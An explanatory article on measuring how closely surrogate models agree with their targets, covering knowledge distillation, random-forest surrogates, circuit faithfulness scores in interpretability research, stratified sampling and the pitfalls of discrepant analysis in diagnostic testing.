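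The full 86% agreement is useful to an overseer who only wants to predict the teacher's answers. But because the student barely beats the control, an overseer can learn little from it about what is peculiar to this teacher, such as a bad rule that similar networks lack.

Someone who uses an open language model as a surrogate for a closed one can't train a second closed model as a control, but they can measure how often other open models of similar accuracy agree with the closed one. If their chosen surrogate agrees no more often than the others, they have no reason, based on outputs, to think it resembles the closed model more than the others do.

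### Why the copies fail

A student network can closely copy its teacher on an easy task. Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher network to read handwritten digits from only 200 examples, and it was 84% to 86% accurate. With enough training images, a student of the same design agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it must have reproduced nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

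On CIFAR-100, neither limited capacity nor the choice of network design explains why students failed to match their teachers. Students with the same design as their teachers had enough capacity to copy them, and doubling a student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points. VGG, a different network design, reached at most 85% agreement.

The choice of training photographs was not the main problem either. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained an ensemble on one half. A student trained on the other half agreed with the ensemble more often than one trained on the same half, but it was less accurate. Training a student on both halves worked best, but agreement still reached only about 85%.

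The students often disagreed with their teachers even on the photographs they had trained on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, matched a teacher of the same design on 79% of its training photographs after 300 passes through them, and on 83.3% after 5,000 passes. The teacher's own parameters would have given 100% agreement, but training found that solution only when it started nearby. When Stanton and colleagues set the student's initial parameters to a mixture of 37.5% teacher and 62.5% random values, agreement rose to nearly 100%. With 25% teacher or less, training led to a different solution, and the student disagreed with the teacher substantially.

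Anyone who builds a surrogate by distillation can therefore also benefit from measuring agreement on the training inputs. Low agreement there means that the training procedure has failed to fit the target's outputs, although high agreement proves little about new inputs. Giving the surrogate more examples may make fitting them harder. In the experiments with computer-generated pictures, agreement on the training set fell as the set grew, even though agreement on test photographs rose.

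### Do language models copy their teachers?

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama language models into smaller students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared three distillation methods with ordinary training on correct answers. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's average accuracy on mathematics problems by about 10 points but made almost no difference to the largest.

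Agreement with the teacher also rose. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems in words, the smallest Qwen student matched the answers of a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 73.7% of problems before distillation and 84.7% afterwards. This looks like successful copying until one compares it with the models' accuracies. Wrong numerical answers seldom coincide by accident, so if two models' errors are unrelated, they should agree on roughly the share of problems that both get right, which is the product of their accuracies:

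| Student and teacher | Measured before | Expected before | Measured after | Expected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | 73.7% | 73.3% | 84.7% | 83–88% |
| Llama 1B and 8B | 62.5% | 60.5% | 71.5% | 69–82% |

The ranges in the last column cover the three distillation methods, which produced students with different accuracies. In both pairs, the students' higher accuracy is enough to explain the rise in agreement on MultiArith.

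On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, accuracy alone doesn't explain the agreement between the same Qwen models, which rose from 71.4% to 81.8%. Agreement was 5 points above the product of the models' accuracies before distillation and 7 to 12 points above it afterwards. The student may have picked up some of its teacher's particular answers, but a control with an unrelated teacher would be needed to rule out that the same problems are hard for both models.

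Ramesh and colleagues also correlated agreement with student performance across their pairs of models. The rank correlation was −0.63 on MultiArith, which they take as a sign that effective students depart from their teachers. But "performance" here seems to mean improvement from distillation, not accuracy, since they describe a correlation of −0.66 between performance and model size as smaller models benefiting more.

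If so, model size could produce the negative correlation by itself, because larger students would agree more with the teacher and improve less even if departing from the teacher never improved accuracy. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen student already solved 96.8% of the MultiArith problems, so it had little room to improve. After distillation, its accuracy and the teacher's were so high that they had to agree on at least 92% of problems. The smallest student improved by 10 to 15 points and agreed with the teacher on 84.7% of problems.

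The "fidelity" in the paper's title is a different measure, of how much the wording of the student's written reasoning overlaps with the teacher's. It had little or no correlation with performance on mathematics. In one example, the student followed the teacher's steps but wrote 37 instead of 33, so its fidelity was high but its answer was wrong. In another, the two models reached the right answer by different steps.

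### When agreement and accuracy rise together

A student with much less training data than its teacher has more to gain by copying. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of identical students on the same fraction of the teacher's data. One student in each pair learned from the teacher's probabilities and the other from the true labels. These are the accuracies for CIFAR-100:

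| Share of the teacher's data | Trained on labels | Trained on the teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

For each pair, Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the label-trained one did. This extra agreement correlated strongly and positively with the distilled student's extra accuracy across several datasets. They therefore revise Stanton and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that most of the benefit of distillation goes along with closer agreement, although agreement never reaches 100% and doesn't need to for the student to benefit.

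The two studies are compatible. A student that has seen a tenth of the data is far worse than its teacher if it learns from labels alone, so moving towards the teacher's answers corrects many more mistakes than it introduces. When both have seen all the data, they are about equally good, and moving towards the teacher's answers introduces as many mistakes as it corrects.

The correlation doesn't prove that copying causes the improvement, because anything that makes a weak student more accurate will tend to raise its agreement with a good teacher. A student with 35% accuracy can agree with a teacher with 74% accuracy on at most 61% of photographs. If the student's accuracy rises to 61%, the maximum agreement rises to about 87%. Comparing the student with one trained on labels corrects for the amount of data but not for this effect. Comparing it with a student of an unrelated teacher would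 correct for both.

More data didn't produce perfect copies either. Lanzillotta and colleagues used a large artificial extension of CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, to give some students up to 20 times as much data as their teacher had seen. Agreement on training and test pictures converged to the same level, but that level was below 100% even when the student was larger than the teacher. They warn that they hadn't tuned the training settings for these experiments, so better training might have raised agreement further.

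### Trees and rules for random forests

A surrogate meant for people to read has to be small, which is another reason for it to differ from its target. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods that turn a random forest into a readable model, using 67 real datasets and 11 kinds of artificial data. They scored each surrogate on how closely its predictions matched the forest's on new inputs and, separately, on how closely the variables it used matched those in the forest's trees.

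No method was best at everything. When the outcome was a number, SLIM, which grows a tree and puts a separate linear formula at the end of each branch, matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of 28 real datasets. When the outcome was a category, inTrees, which collects rules from the forest's own trees, simplifies them and keeps a short list, had the best average rank.

A much simpler method, the "most representative tree", best matched the variables the forest used. It picks the one tree in the forest that most resembles the others. But its numerical predictions matched the forest's comparatively poorly, and in two of the artificial tasks it was the best of all the methods on variables and the worst on predictions. A single tree can use much the same variables as the forest's hundreds of trees and still make predictions far from their average.

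The opposite also happened, on an artificial task with 20 variables, of which only two affected the outcome, and only in combination. RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules, matched the forest's predictions best but used noticeably different variables from the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement on predictions is not enough to justify treating a surrogate's decisions as the forest's.

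Their measure of structure is fairly crude, however, because it compares which variables the models use, not how they use them. On an artificial task with only two variables, ten methods scored perfectly because they used the same variables as the forest, although their predictions differed. The measure also missed the variables in GUIDE, another tree method, when GUIDE fitted a single linear formula with no branches. A match on variables is therefore closer to an aggregate match than to evidence that two models make each decision in the same way.

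A surrogate can match the structure of a forest that has learned irrelevant details. In an artificial task, only eight of 100 variables affected the outcome. The most representative tree had 671 decisions and used all 100 variables. Because this tree comes from the forest, the forest used the 92 irrelevant variables too. Another method, Node Harvest, typically used seven of the eight relevant variables and no irrelevant ones. An analyst would learn more from Node Harvest about what drives the outcome, but the representative tree is better evidence of which variables the forest uses.

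The study includes something close to the control of Stanton and colleagues, an ordinary decision tree trained on the true outcomes rather than the forest's predictions. In the artificial tasks with categories, this tree was one of the two methods that matched the forest's predictions best on average. It came first on one of these tasks, reading digits from a faulty display with many irrelevant variables, so training on the forest's outputs gave the other methods no advantage there. With numerical outcomes, the tree was generally among the poorer matches, so training on the forest's outputs did help.

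The main results are ranks, which don't show how far apart the methods were. A surrogate can rank first on a dataset and still disagree with the forest too often for a particular use. Missing results also affect the ranking. Node Harvest did well on the artificial data but produced results for only 13 of the 28 real datasets with numerical outcomes, so its average rank there comes from a different set of mostly smaller datasets. A user choosing between these methods would still need to measure the disagreement on their own data.

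### How researchers score a circuit

Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network. The usual example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary".

The model gives every possible next word a raw score, its logit. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. Write $d_M(x)$ for this difference when the full model reads sentence $x$, and $d_C(x)$ for the difference when researchers disable everything outside the circuit. The usual score, which the circuit literature calls "faithfulness", is the circuit's average difference as a share of the full model's:

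$$S = \frac{\sum_i d_C(x_i)}{\sum_i d_M(x_i)}$$

A score of 100% looks like a perfect match, but this is an aggregate score, and gains and losses can cancel. Here are invented logit differences for four sentences:

| Sentence | Full model | Circuit | Circuit minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The circuit scores 100% although it never gives the model's value, and on the third sentence it prefers the wrong name.

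The score can also exceed 100%, because some components of a network may lower its preference for the right name. If these components lie outside the circuit, disabling them makes that preference stronger than in the full model. For example, if the average difference is 6 for the circuit and 3 for the model, the score is 200%. This is a good result for someone who wants a circuit that performs the task well, but as a description of the model, the circuit is as far off as one that scores 0%, because both circuits' averages differ from the model's by 3.

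*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) writes the score as a ratio for a single sentence. Averaging these ratios can give a different result from dividing the averages. The four ratios in the table are 150%, 167%, −50% and 67%, and their average is 83%. Averaging ratios also gives a lot of weight to any sentence on which the full model hardly prefers either name. If the model's difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is 1, the sentence scores 1,000%.

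Taking the size of the difference on each sentence before averaging prevents cancellation. One such score is

$$S' = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left|d_C(x_i)-d_M(x_i)\right|}{\sum_i \left|d_M(x_i)\right|}$$

It reaches 100% only if the circuit reproduces the model's difference on every sentence, and overshooting that difference lowers it as much as falling short by the same amount. For the four sentences, it is 33%.

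Both scores look at only two words. A circuit could give "Mary" and "John" exactly the right logits relative to each other and still prefer some third word to both of them. To catch this, researchers can compare the probabilities of all possible next words. If the full model gives word $k$ the probability $m_k$ and the circuit gives it $c_k$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

$$D = \sum_k m_k \ln\frac{m_k}{c_k}$$

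The divergence is 0 when the circuit and the model give every word the same probability and positive otherwise, so errors on different sentences can't cancel out in the average. If the model is practically certain of one word, a divergence of 1 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 37%, and a divergence of 5 means about 0.7%.

### The worst sentences for three circuits

An average divergence can still hide rare failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their models. One was the circuit for indirect objects. Another, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation will describe next.

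To disable a component, they replaced its output with the output it produces when the model reads a different, "corrupted" input. For each task, they tested all one million pairings of 1,000 inputs with 1,000 corrupted inputs.

In the main test, any input could be paired with any corrupted input. A milder test, also with a million pairs for each circuit, followed the original studies more closely. For the indirect-object task, for example, both sentences had to mention the same place and object, so only the names differed.

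| Circuit | Corrupted inputs | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Similar | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python parameters | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python parameters | Similar | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Later year | Similar | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

In the milder test, the indirect-object circuit does fairly well on average. Where the model is certain of a name, a divergence of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of 55% from the circuit. But on one pair in a hundred the divergence is at least 2.49, which corresponds to about 8%, and on the worst pair it corresponds to roughly one chance in 7,000. (The maximum in a sample only shows that the true worst case is at least this bad.)

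In the main test, the ten worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit all came from ordinary-looking sentences about someone giving a kiss, a necklace or a basketball. The full model preferred the right name every time, but the circuit's top prediction was "them" in eight of the ten. Noting the romantic objects, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

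In all ten pairs, a man also gives the object to a woman, and the corrupted sentence contains only men's names. Based on these pairs alone, gender would explain the failures at least as well as romance, especially since four of the ten, including the worst, involve a basketball.

The milder test helps separate the two explanations. In its ten worst pairs, most recipients are men, but seven of the objects are still kisses or necklaces. In all ten, the circuit's first choice was the giver's name, the mistake it is supposed to prevent. When the researchers grouped the main test's million pairs by object, kisses and necklaces again had especially large divergences. This is good evidence that the object matters, but it doesn't establish which component responds to it. The sentences also mentioned only eight different objects, too few to tell whether romance is the relevant category.

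For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs in the main test used the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In most of them the circuit predicted "file", although the word wasn't in the input it was supposed to complete. Some component outside the circuit must have carried the word over from the corrupted input. If the circuit contained everything that matters for the task, that component's output would not have affected the prediction.

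The year circuit had no comparable failures. Its worst cases in the main test were sentences with a late starting year, such as 1694, which leave few valid answers. The corrupted sentences had starting years ending in 01, which allow almost any answer. The circuit's first choice still matched the model's in all ten of these worst cases. In the milder test, the model's first choice after 1520 was 1530 and the circuit's was 1521. Both are valid, so the difference doesn't matter if the claim is only that the circuit finds a later year, but it does matter for predicting the model's answer.

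### The score depends on how researchers disable the rest

The two tests give very different results for the same circuit in the same model. For indirect objects, the mean divergence is nearly nine times as large when the corrupted sentence can mention a different place and object.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harder test on the grounds that the explanation of this circuit never refers to places or objects. If the explanation is complete, changing them outside the circuit should do no harm. One could reply that the explanation covers only how the model chooses between names. The rest of the network still has to work out that a name should come next at all, and feeding it an unrelated sentence may disturb that. The two tests therefore check different claims about the circuit.

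Miller and colleagues make this point about circuit scores in general. They list six choices that researchers make when they disable parts of a model. No two of the seven earlier studies they compare made all six choices the same way.

One choice is what replaces a component's normal output. Zeros remove everything the component contributes and can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The component's average output over many similar sentences keeps what those sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes only what varies between them. Its output on one corrupted sentence also keeps the shared part, but adds information specific to that sentence, as happened with "file".

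Researchers can also disable either whole components or single connections between them. The team that discovered the indirect-object circuit described it as a set of connections but tested it by disabling whole components, so any two components inside the circuit could still communicate through connections that the circuit leaves out. Disabling the connections outside the circuit is a stricter test, because information from the sentence can then reach the output only through the circuit's own connections.

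Tests also differ in how they treat positions in the sentence. A circuit may include a component only at a particular word, such as the second "John". One test disables the component at all other words, and another leaves it running at every word. The second test gives the circuit access to information that, according to its description, it doesn't use.

Researchers can test a circuit by giving the model a normal sentence and disabling everything outside the circuit, or by giving it a corrupted sentence and restoring the circuit's normal outputs. Both procedures test whether the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's answer, but in the second, information from the normal sentence can leave the circuit and pass through the rest of the network.

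Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits, including the ones for indirect objects and Python parameters, and found that seemingly minor changes of this kind altered the scores considerably. They conclude that a score reflects the test as well as the circuit, and that the task a circuit has to perform depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. They don't recommend one correct method, but they want researchers to state exactly what they claim about a circuit. For example, the claim that a circuit is enough to choose between two names when the rest of the model receives its average input is narrower than the claim that it explains how the model completes sentences with two names.

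Both studies date from 2024 and tested circuits that other researchers had published in 2022 and 2023, so their figures are weak evidence of how well later circuits perform. Circuit Tracer, a newer tool, works on a replacement model, so researchers need to compare the circuit with the replacement and the replacement with the target. If each pair gives the same answer on 95% of inputs, the circuit and the target may agree on as few as 90%.

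## Which inputs should agreement be measured on?

The circuits' scores depended heavily on which sentences researchers tested them on. Any surrogate can likewise agree with its target on some inputs and not others, so an agreement figure applies only to the mix of inputs it was measured on.

### Common inputs dominate the average

Suppose the test inputs fall into separate regions. Let $w_k$ be the share of inputs in region $k$ and $D_k$ the disagreement there, measured either as a rate or as a mean squared difference. Then the overall disagreement is

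$$D = \sum_k w_k D_k$$

A region with 1% of the inputs can add at most one percentage point to the disagreement rate, even if the surrogate disagrees with the model on every input in it. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm always expands the branch that contributes most to this rate, which raises overall agreement efficiently but tends to leave rare regions until last.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the effect on local surrogates. The target was a small neural network that sorted points on a plane into two classes. Burger picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided and fitted a simple formula around each one, using random variations of the point. Fresh variations then served as the test inputs:

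| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The disagreement is a squared difference between two probabilities, so 0.109 means they typically differ by 33 percentage points and 0.054 means 23. Skill is the fraction by which the surrogate reduces the squared error of always guessing the network's average output over the inputs used for fitting. The surrogates reduced that error by about three quarters over the whole neighbourhood, but by only a quarter close to the points they were meant to explain.

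The innermost region contributes less than 0.005 to the overall disagreement. Even a surrogate that was perfect there would score 0.049 overall. The problem gets worse with more features. If Burger had varied ten features in the same way instead of two, fewer than one test input in 500 million would have been within 0.3 of the explained point.

Burger chose only points on the boundary between the classes, where a simple formula may do worse than elsewhere, so the size of the gap may differ at other points. The overall figure also correctly summarizes the inputs it covers, and misleads only readers who take it as evidence about the explained point.

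Random variations can also produce inputs that never occur. In a second experiment, Burger varied five features from US census records, including capital gains and losses, which can't be negative. About 73% of the generated records were impossible, mostly because a gain or loss was negative. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. Drawing from the 150 most similar real records avoided the problem entirely. Agreement on impossible records is poor evidence of agreement on real ones, though there may be good reasons to study hypothetical inputs.

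### The slices an overseer would choose

An overseer of the bank's payment model would start with the payments the target flags, because the bank acts on those. Positive agreement covers them. The comparison should also include the payments that only the surrogate flags, since they are its false alarms.

Payments near the threshold for a flag are another natural choice because they are the only ones where a small difference between the two scores changes the decision. Surrogates may also be less reliable on uncertain inputs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of language models, found that when a student was confident, its confidence matched its teacher's, but less confident students increasingly underestimated their confidence as the teacher got larger.

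Rare groups of customers need their own agreement figure because they barely affect the average. Inputs unlike those used to build the surrogate, such as a type of payment the bank has only just begun to accept, also need their own figure because the surrogate was not fitted to match the target on them.

Finally, some errors matter more than others. If 1% of payments account for half of the money, a surrogate that disagrees with the model on all of those payments and agrees on the rest has 99% agreement by number and 50% by value. The overseer should choose the slices before seeing the results, because among 20 arbitrary slices one or two will look bad by chance.

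### Fidelity for different groups of people

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared fidelity between groups defined by sex or race. They trained models on four datasets and explained them with several kinds of surrogate. One was LIME, which fits a small linear formula around each person, and another was a single decision tree for everyone. The table shows how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the target was a neural network:

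| What the network predicted | Groups | LIME | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 points | 11.5 points |
| High income | Two sexes | 6.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

Only some of the gaps were large. The largest gap is the least certain, because the bar exam test set had only about 2,000 students in five groups, and picking the worst of several noisy figures exaggerates it.

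Comparing a group with the average can also understate the difference between groups. For LIME on the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below average. These figures imply that this sex made up about two thirds of the people, which pulled the average towards its score. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the group with the lowest fidelity is not always a minority, so an overseer who checked only minorities could miss it.

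Uneven fidelity matters most to someone who reads the surrogate to judge whether the target treats groups equally. Write $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$ for the shares of two groups that the target flags, and $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_2$ for the surrogate's shares. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a version of this identity:

$$(\bar g_1-\bar g_2)-(\bar f_1-\bar f_2) = (\bar g_1-\bar f_1)-(\bar g_2-\bar f_2)$$

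If the target flags 10% of each group and the surrogate flags 10% of one and 16% of the other, the surrogate makes an even-handed target look biased. A surrogate can also hide a real bias in the target.

Changing how the surrogate was trained reduced the gaps only sometimes. Giving extra weight to the examples that LIME got wrong reduced them on three of the four datasets, but balancing the groups in the tree's training data mostly didn't reduce them.

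### New kinds of input

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied surrogates made by simplifying part of a network. They trained small language models to close brackets in strings such as "([]){}", with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. One attention layer in these models finds the bracket that still needs closing. They simplified this layer by compressing the vectors it uses for the search to a few dimensions.

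With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still closed brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. Anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

Another simplification made the layer attend to only one earlier bracket. It was faithful to the original model on unfamiliar patterns, but slightly more accurate than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so the two disagreed on some of those inputs. Faithfulness on one kind of new input therefore didn't guarantee faithfulness on another.

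Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to continue Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java didn't reduce agreement. The gap was small for spaces and keywords and largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. For those names, simplifying one component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. These percentages cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so they don't show whether the simplified versions reproduce its mistakes.

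One likely cause is that Friedman and colleagues fitted the compression to 1,000 training examples. It keeps whatever varies most among those examples, so it can drop a feature that matters only for unusual inputs. But unfamiliar inputs don't always lower fidelity. Eshbaugh's network for house prices wasn't trained on the lowest or highest incomes, and the formula matched it much less well for the lowest but about as well as usual for the highest.

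A fall in fidelity is informative only if the surrogate worked in the first place. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one version of a task against other versions. With one circuit-finding method, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 even on the version they were found on. Four of those scored zero or less, no better than the model with everything disabled.

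### A safety filter and its imitators

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained several small student models to imitate a teacher, Llama Guard 3, a language model that labels prompts as safe or harmful. The teacher labelled about 97,000 prompts, and the students trained on a lightly corrected version of those labels. The team then scored the teacher and students on 6,361 other prompts that had independent labels.

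The main comparison used only harmful prompts and a score averaged over seven kinds of harm. The simplest student, a formula based on short runs of words and letters, came closest to the teacher, scoring 0.529 against 0.556, though its lead over the better of the other students was within the margin of error. But on 600 harmless prompts, it raised false alarms on 25.2%, compared with 4.8% for the teacher.

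These scores compare each model with the true labels, so they only set limits on agreement. The formula and the teacher must disagree on at least 20.4% of the harmless prompts. Another student, a language model with half a billion parameters, raised 23 false alarms and the teacher raised 29, so those two could disagree on 6 to 52 of the 600 prompts.

### Measuring rare slices without distorting the total

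If both models take little compute to run, the bank can compare them on every payment. But suppose the surrogate is a large open model, and the bank has enough compute to run it on only 3,000 of last month's million payments. The target flagged 1% of the million. A simple random sample would contain about 30 flagged payments, and if the models disagreed on 30% of those, the margin of error on that rate would be about 16 percentage points.

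Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a separate random sample from each slice. The bank already has the target's scores in its logs, so it can sort the payments before it runs the surrogate. Here are invented results for 1,000 payments from each of three slices:

| Slice | Payments | Disagreements in 1,000 | Weight of each | Estimated disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the target | 10,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
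| Unflagged, near the threshold | 40,000 | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| All others | 950,000 | 2 | 950 | 1,900 |

The bank weights each sampled payment by the number of payments in its slice divided by the number sampled from that slice. The weighted total is 8,900 disagreements in a million payments, or 0.89%. Without the weights, the bank would count 402 disagreements in 3,000 payments and report 13.4%. The margin of error for flagged payments shrinks to about three percentage points, and in this example even the overall figure is slightly more precise than with a simple random sample.

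The estimate is weak in the last row, where two disagreements are scaled up to 1,900. The bank can't skip the large, easy slice, because even a low disagreement rate there can add up to many payments.

Weighting gives an unbiased total only if the bank draws at random within each slice. If someone adds payments because they look tricky, no weight can correct for that choice. Results on those payments should be reported separately, as should results from a search for a circuit's worst inputs.

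If the bank's customers change, it can put new shares into the formula, provided that the models still disagree equally often within each slice. That can fail. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests in the United States, gives an invented example in FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A new test and an older one examine 220 people whose true condition is also known:

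| | Both positive | Only new positive | Only old positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 people with the disease | 39 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 169 people without it | 1 | 0 | 3 | 165 |

The new test is positive for 40 of the 44 people who test positive on the old one, so positive agreement is 90.9%. If there were four times as many people without the disease and the tests behaved as before, positive agreement would fall to 43 out of 56, or 76.8%, because more of the old test's positives would be false alarms, which the new test rarely shares. A surrogate's agreement on the payments its target flags could fall for the same reason if fraud became rarer.

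### Do the disagreements lean one way?

After measuring how often two models disagree, a researcher can study the disagreements themselves. The first step is to cross-tabulate the answers. With two possible answers, let $b$ be the number of inputs that only the target flags and $c$ the number that only the surrogate flags. If neither direction were more likely, $b$ and $c$ would differ only by chance. McNemar's test checks this with

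$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

When there is no lean, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

*Clinical performance of Abbott ID NOW™ COVID-19 2.0 rapid molecular point-of-care test* reports results from 1,630 people. The rapid test and a laboratory test called Panther disagreed about 63 of them. Only the rapid test was positive for 23, and only Panther for 40, which gives a McNemar statistic of 4.6, modest evidence that Panther returns positives more often. Against a laboratory test from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the counts were 22 and 114, which gives 62. That imbalance is far too large to be chance, though the counts don't show which test was right.

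McNemar's test only checks whether the two models' flag rates are equal, though it is easy to misread as a test of agreement. The difference between those rates is $(b-c)/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. In the rare-flag example, the target alone flagged 60 inputs and the surrogate alone flagged another 60, so the difference is exactly 0 even though the surrogate missed most of the target's flags.

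The test is more useful within slices of the data. Those 120 disagreements might consist of 50 foreign payments that only the target flags and 10 that only the surrogate flags, with the reverse for domestic payments. The test statistic would then be 27 in each slice. The surrogate would be flagging too few foreign payments and too many domestic ones, and these errors would cancel in the total.

### Reading the disagreements and finding a rule

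The next step is to read the disagreeing cases and group them by what they have in common. It helps to read a random sample of agreeing cases too, for comparison. A 70% share of new customers among the disagreements, for example, matters only if new customers make far fewer than 70% of all payments.

A rule that predicts disagreement is more useful than a list of examples. One way to find such a rule is to label each input "agree" or "disagree" and fit a small decision tree to those labels. Suppose the models disagree on 890 of 100,000 payments, and the tree picks out foreign payments above €5,000. If this group contains 2,000 payments and 400 of the disagreements, the models disagree on 20% of payments inside the group and 0.5% outside it. The bank should confirm the rule on payments it didn't use to find it, because a search through many rules will turn up some that fit by chance.

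The overseer can then repair the surrogate, or keep it but stop using it for large foreign payments. If no rule holds up on new data, the disagreements may be noise. Running the target twice on a random sample of inputs will show how much its outputs vary. Rerunning only the inputs where the models disagreed causes a different problem.

### The error of discrepant analysis

Medical researchers have often run a third test only on the cases where the first two disagreed, then used its results to correct their original ones. This is called discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

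In the example with 220 people, the new test and the old one agree on 211, or 95.9%. Suppose the researchers retest the other nine people with a perfect third test. Its results match the new test's for eight of them, and the researchers correct the old test's results for those eight. Agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. In the corrected table, the new test appears to miss one of 46 people with the disease, but it actually misses seven of 51. The old test also missed six of those seven, so the two tests agreed on those six people and the researchers didn't retest them.

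The procedure can turn disagreement into agreement but never the reverse, so apparent agreement can't fall. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise apparent agreement.

Rerunning a language model can raise measured agreement by chance. Suppose a target and a surrogate each independently answer "yes" to a question 70% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. If a researcher reruns the target after each disagreement and accepts the new answer whenever it matches, agreement rises to 79%, although neither model has changed. A similar bias arises when a program compares written answers and a person reviews only the pairs it marked as different. The reviewer will correct some missed matches but never sees the pairs that the program wrongly accepted as matches.

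A source of correct answers can help measure accuracy but not fidelity. The nine retests show that the new test was right about seven more people than the old one, since the cases where the two tests agree count equally for both. The retests don't show how accurate either test is.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that figures corrected by discrepant analysis are always higher than the original ones but not always further from the truth. In their invented example, the new test appears to detect 90.0% of cases when judged against the old test, and the true figure is 95.6%. Discrepant analysis would give 98.6%, which is too high but closer. Researchers can't know whether the correction brings them closer to the truth without checking some of the cases where the two tests agree.

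That is the remedy Hawkins and colleagues develop, and it is stratified sampling again, with the four cells of the table as slices. They start with 3,000 specimens and send 200 from each cell to a perfect third test:

| Cell | Specimens | Diseased among the 200 tested | Estimated diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Only new positive | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Only old positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
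| Both negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test detects an estimated 1,950 of 2,040 diseased specimens, or 95.6%. This estimate requires 800 runs of the third test, whereas checking the new test directly against the third test would require about 1,450 runs for the same precision.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, describes discrepant analysis as typically not recommended, but laboratories still use it. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers retested only the specimens on which two tests disagreed, then used the majority result of the three tests as the standard. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports such retests more safely. It states that the third test agreed with the new one on 55 of 86 disagreements, but leaves the original results unchanged.

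### Errors that both models share

When two models make the same mistake, it doesn't show up as a disagreement. In the FDA's example, the new test is wrong about eight people, and the old test makes the same mistake on seven of them. Someone who checked only the disagreements would find just one of the new test's eight errors.

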